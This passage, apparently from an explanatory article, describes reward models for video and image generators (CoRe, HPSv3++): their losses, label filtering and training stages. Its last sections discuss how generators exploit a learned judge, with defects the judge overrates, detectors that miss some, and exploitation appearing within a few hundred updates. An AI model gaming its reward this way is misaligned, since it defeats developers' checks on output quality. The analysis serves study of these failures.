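CoRe adds a third group of examples, real videos that are labelled as poor, for instance because little moves in them. Let $\ell$ be the judge's score, $x^+$ a good real video, $x^-$ a poor real one and $\hat x$ a generated one. The judge's loss is

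$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(x^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each term is a Bradley–Terry loss. The second compares two real videos, so the judge can't reduce it by spotting traces of the generator and has to learn some difference in quality.

Su and colleagues also changed the generator's target so that its reward stops rising once its video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt. In the earlier example, a generator that stopped at the score of a good photograph would never produce the neon pictures. They added a further term to keep the judge's internal features of generated videos close to those of good real ones.

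The method avoided the collapse. After 600 updates, the motion score had risen from 68 to 87 and the average of six automatic measures from 81.4 to 84.1, but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4 and subject consistency from 96.4 to 92.9. An automatic average doesn't measure whether viewers would accept these losses in exchange for more motion.

### A judge that knows the stage of training

*HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, prepares the reward model for newer and more heavily trained generators. It uses new human preferences on pictures from Qwen-Image, a generator not used for HPSv3's training data. Both pictures in a pair come from the same generator, as do the groups of pictures that the reward model later ranks during generator training. Annotators judged aesthetics and fit to the prompt separately, and 212,000 labelled pairs remained after filtering.

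The filter drops a human label if both HPSv3 and a VLM disagree with it, and it removed about a third of the original labels. Many of these were probably careless, but the filter may also remove some of the most useful pairs. If people correctly reject a picture that both models overrate, the filter deletes an example that could teach the new judge about their shared error.

The training has two stages. In the first, the judge learns from the new pairs without forgetting the old ones. If an update for new data would work against the old data, the program removes the conflicting part:

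$$g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{old}}$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the gradients on the two datasets.

In the second stage, the judge also receives an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network infers from the picture, and the generator's progress through reinforcement learning. The researchers had noticed that HPSv3's scores bunch together as training continues and the pictures become more alike. So they trained the new judge on unlabelled pictures from four generators at different stages of training, and rewarded it for spreading its scores further apart.

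Accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs rose from 76.9% with HPSv3 to 86.7% with the new judge, and almost all of the gain came in the second stage. The researchers also trained Qwen-Image with each judge, and 12 people preferred the images from the version trained with the new judge in 77.5% of comparisons over 100 prompts. This shows that the new judge is a clearly better reward than HPSv3, but not whether either trained generator was better than the original Qwen-Image.

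The wider spread of scores probably explains little of the gain. Raising the training-progress input widens the scores even when the pictures stay the same, but the researchers trained with Flow-GRPO, whose normalisation cancels any uniform widening. The new reward model can therefore help only by ranking pictures better or by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. It still depends on human labels to correct its rankings, because the unlabelled pictures don't show which of two pictures people would choose.

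### Whether the new judge can be exploited

A detector for a known trick still misses some cases. In the earlier example, one picture in 1,000 has a defect that the judge scores at 6. If a detector catches 90% of these defects, the chance that a set of 1,000 pictures contains an undetected one falls from 63% to about 10%, and the average quality of the winner rises from −1.1 to about 1.8. With 10,000 pictures, the chance is 63% again and the average winner is again worse than a random picture, so missing one defect in ten allows ten times as much search before the same failure returns.

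Training makes this worse because it can increase the share of the generator's pictures that have undetected defects. A developer would then have to inspect the new pictures, name the new trick and write another question. Ban and colleagues did this once, after one round of training, and do not report which tricks a second round would reveal.

Developers can retrain the reward model against references without first identifying the exploit, but the model learns only differences that its network can represent and that comparison with the references reveals. A generator can also match the references in those features while differing from them in others. New human labels can reveal faults that the references share, provided that people see the current generator's output and notice the faults. But Su and colleagues' generator began exploiting its reward model within a few hundred updates, far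 faster than annotators could judge its latest videos, so a developer would have to pause training to collect new labels.
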